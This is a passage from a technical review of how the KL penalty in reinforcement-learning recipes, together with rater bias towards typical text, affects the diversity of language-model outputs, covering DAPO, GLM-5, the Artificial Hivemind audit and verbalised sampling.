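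Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a narrower range of social perspectives in aligned models' responses. Their chat tests show that Soft Preference Learning widens the range, but those tests measure how much responses differ from one another without comparing them with a survey. A model that gave each of four policies 25% would count as more varied than one that matched the public's views, although it would understate the leading policy's 55% support by 30 points.

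## Observation: released models and published training recipes

Published recipes for reinforcement learning differ on whether to include the KL penalty, but several of the largest open models are now trained without it. *DAPO* and Liu et al. dropped it in March 2025 for mathematical reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, kept it. Other papers used similar training for spatial questions about visual scenes (*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, 2025; *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025), satellite images (*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, 2025), translation (*MT-R1-Zero*, 2025) and reasoning with tools (*DeepTool*, 2026).

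The reports *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) describe models released for public use. Lambert covers Moonshot AI's Kimi models and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal.

| Recipe | Year | β | Reason given or result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 2025 | 0 | Long reasoning moves the model far from its start anyway |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 0 | Rule-based rewards make it less necessary; saves memory |
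| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 2025 | above 0 | Follows DeepSeek-R1's recipe |
| *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* | 2025 | 0.04 | The original GRPO default |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | 2025 | as low as 0.0001 | Training easily collapsed at β = 0 |
| *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* | 2025 | 0.001 | Steadier than 0.04, and slightly better on three of four measures |
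| *MT-R1-Zero* | 2025 | above 0, with a test at 0 | The penalty limited length but not gains in quality |
| *Yuan3.0 Flash* | 2026 | 0 | Builds on DAPO |
| *GLM-5* | 2026 | 0 | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3, according to Lambert | to 2026 | 0 | Training uses no reference model at all |
| TMax, according to Lambert | 2026 | 0 | A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward |
| *DeepTool* | 2026 | 0 | The published loss contains the penalty, with its coefficient set to zero |

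Developers chose β by watching reward and stability, and none of their reasons concerned variety or calibration. Even on reward and stability, the results conflict. The stronger penalty of 0.04 caused about 200 steps of long, often nonsensical responses in the satellite study, whereas removing the penalty caused problems in the visual-spatial study.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that GRPO collapsed at β = 0 when the only reward came at the end of a task. Its penalty, with β = 0.04, measured how far the model had moved from the one that generated the latest samples. Such a penalty slows each update but does not limit the total distance from the starting model, so its β is not comparable to the others.

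The GLM-5 report omits the KL penalty in the reasoning stage, where rewards are binary. Some of those rewards come from judge models, so the argument that a rule-based check needs no penalty covers only part of the training. The report's β = 2 is a limit for discarding tokens and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

### How much a published β tells

Even 0.04, the largest value in the table, is close to the zero-temperature limit. With a 0/1 reward, the optimum at that setting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most about 0.5 for 0/1 rewards, so it at least doubles the reward's weight. Keeping a penalty this small, rather than removing it, therefore hardly changes the optimum's accuracy. It can still affect which correct answers remain likely and how training reaches the optimum.

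The software may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples. The simplest estimate is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled response. Subtracting β times this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding it directly to the training loss does not, because the software then differentiates only the log-probability of the sampled tokens. That gradient averages to zero over the model's own samples, so for any β the term adds noise but no penalty on average.

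Shah and colleagues tried this faulty version with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training became unstable at two of the four values for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GRPO's usual estimate also has a biased gradient when added to the loss, though training with it stayed stable. Models trained with the correct version did better on the mathematics they were trained for and on science questions outside the training data. Two recipes that report β = 0.001 may therefore restrain their models differently.

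### What restrains a run at β = 0

Clipping limits how far a model moves on each batch of samples. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was generated. Once this ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the objective.

This restraint is tighter for rare tokens. *DAPO* points out that a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Even rising by the maximum each round, a token would need 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50%. DAPO raises the upper bound to 1.28, which cuts this to 16 rounds, and leaves the lower bound unchanged because loosening it could drive rare tokens to zero. The change kept entropy higher and accompanied a rise from 36% to 38% on AIME 2024. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies much longer training, also sets the two bounds separately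 to preserve entropy.

Clipping does nothing when training uses each batch for a single update, since the ratio is then 1. GLM-5 trains entirely on fresh samples and uses a different safeguard. Its training software and its text-generating software compute slightly different probabilities, and the recipe excludes any token for which one probability is more than twice the other. Lambert sees this as the new direction of regularisation. In agent tasks with 20 or more turns, the pressing problem is the gap between the model in training and the model that produced the samples, which a penalty tied to the starting model does not address directly.

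A numerical mismatch can also look like the effect of a low β. The GLM-5 developers found that some fast, non-deterministic routines for selecting which earlier text the model attends to made both performance and entropy drop sharply within a few steps. A slower deterministic routine solved the problem.

Training on fresh samples itself limits how far a model moves, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it favours nearby solutions. Lambert cites their result that the KL divergence from the starting model predicts how much earlier ability a model loses, with an R² of 0.96. Lambert also shows a public run of OLMo-2-7B at β = 0. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. A model can still lose much of its variety when the divergence is small, as the tied A–D example showed.

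Many runs are also short or use small learning rates. Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight GPUs. The "Aha Moment" study trained for 1,500 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, the same rate as DAPO and DeepTool.

The training signal from any one problem also fades as the model learns to solve it. If every response in a GRPO group is correct, each reward equals the group's average and the gradient is zero. With 16 responses per problem, as in DAPO, a problem that the model solves 99% of the time produces such a group 85% of the time. But DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, so the model keeps changing in response to other problems.

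GLM-5 reintroduces a KL divergence in its last training stage, where checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. Each token's reward is log(π_teacher/π). Averaged over the model's own samples, this is the negative of KL(π ‖ π_teacher), so maximizing it pulls the model towards its teachers. The stage is meant to recover skills that were damaged after those checkpoints were saved. Some teachers had already gone through reinforcement learning, so copying them may not restore variety that they had lost.

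### Repetition within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) audited more than 70 released models and described 25 in detail. The study took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and drew 50 responses per request from each model at T = 1 with top-p 0.9. It measured how similar the responses were by the cosine between their embeddings, or numerical representations of the texts.

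When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model. Two Qwen models gave the same motto word for word when asked for one about success and wealth, though models from the same developer are the most likely to match.

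Jiang and colleagues overstate their sampling settings when they call them maximally aggressive. At any step where one token has more than 90% of the probability, top-p 0.9 leaves only that token, so decoding is greedy there. The Qwen3-4B-Thinking model described earlier typically gives one token that much probability. Developers' own tests can restrict sampling even more. *DAPO*, for example, evaluates at T = 1 but with top-p 0.7.

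Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the main measurement on 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors on 12 topics, using the same sampling settings with one provider-specific exception. The average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, in line with the first audit.

They dispute what this number means, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much vocabulary even when their ideas differ. To measure this effect, they reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models, comparing only pairs that expressed different ideas. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having a language model label each response's idea and by grouping the embeddings. The last row gives the original audit's figures for all pairs, with responses sampled by a method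 meant to increase variety.

| Pairs answering the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by label | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by embedding group | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea. The observed rate of such scores is still two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated responses as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

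The two papers also disagree about the request for a metaphor about time. The original audit reported two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In the data from the 43 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of responses and weaving in only 3.3%, while the rest used many rarer images. Their figures correct the two-cluster description but make the concentration look stronger, since two randomly chosen responses would both mention a river about 81% of the time. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics in their own test.

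Neither audit has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might also choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of responses from paid volunteers online, but did not use it because they suspected language models had written most of it.

### Shared data and a taste for typical text

A vanishing penalty can explain why one model repeats itself, but not by itself why different models agree, because separate training runs could settle on different answers. Agreement suggests that their reference models or rewards already favoured the same answer. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and contamination with text from other models as possible causes, but say that developers' secrecy prevents a firm conclusion.

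These audits cannot test the penalty either, because developers rarely disclose β for commercial models and no audited model has a released counterpart that differs only in β. Each model has also been through several training stages that can each reduce variety. The known recipes for GLM-5, Yuan3.0 Flash and Kimi K3 help little, because those models appeared after the first audit and the new responses in the second came only from three companies' commercial models.

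Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put much of the blame on the people who compare responses. Psychologists have found that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this taste, the learned reward is roughly

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where α measures the preference for text that the reference model finds typical. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives an optimum proportional to

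π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β ).

Responses of equal quality then no longer keep their reference proportions. In the tied A–D example, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would raise A's share from 53% to 97%. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the most typical of the best responses. Different models would then also give the same responses, provided that the same text is typical under their reference models.

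*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, and α is 0.57 using log-likelihoods from one large base model and 0.65 using those from another. This is good evidence for the bias, but the estimates are harder to use in the formula because they are based on log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula needs the log-likelihood of the whole response. If "per token" means an average, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 for a 100-token response. The exponent at β = 0.1 is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, which would hardly change the A–D proportions.

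Zhang and colleagues contrast this cause in the data with causes in the training algorithm. But the exponent contains both α and β, so a low temperature magnifies any bias the raters have. Their explanation also applies only to rewards learned from people. An automatic check of a final answer does not favour typical wording, so the loss of variety under verifiable rewards must have another cause, such as common answers reinforcing themselves during training.

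*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more comparisons would not remove the raters' bias. It also warns against assuming that every model has collapsed, because some models, on some datasets, produce more varied output than the human text they are meant to match.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalised sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Even if the most likely single joke is the same every time, the most likely list of five contains different jokes.

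They tested the method on creative writing with commercial and open models, drawing 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. The table gives their diversity score, which is 100 times one minus the average similarity.

| | One response at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

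Verbalised sampling raised the score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A plain list achieved 59% to 89% of that gain, so most of the benefit comes from having the model's earlier answers in its context. Human raters also found the responses more varied, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 4 rising from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. Plain lists scored 2.07 for poems and 2.93 for jokes.

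*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking models to give probabilities with their answers. It asked models to list every answer to simple questions and measured the share they covered. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

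The extra variety can improve synthetic training data. *Verbalized Sampling* had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems under each prompting method and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the model's average accuracy on three tests from 27.2% to 26.1%. Training on problems requested in plain lists raised it to 30.5%, and training on problems requested in lists with probabilities raised it to 32.7%.

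These gains suggest that an aligned model can often still produce the alternatives, even when it rarely does so in reply to a plain request. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates that its method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. But a higher diversity score need not mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which nearly tripled the number of directions in which the pooled embeddings varied. The effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.
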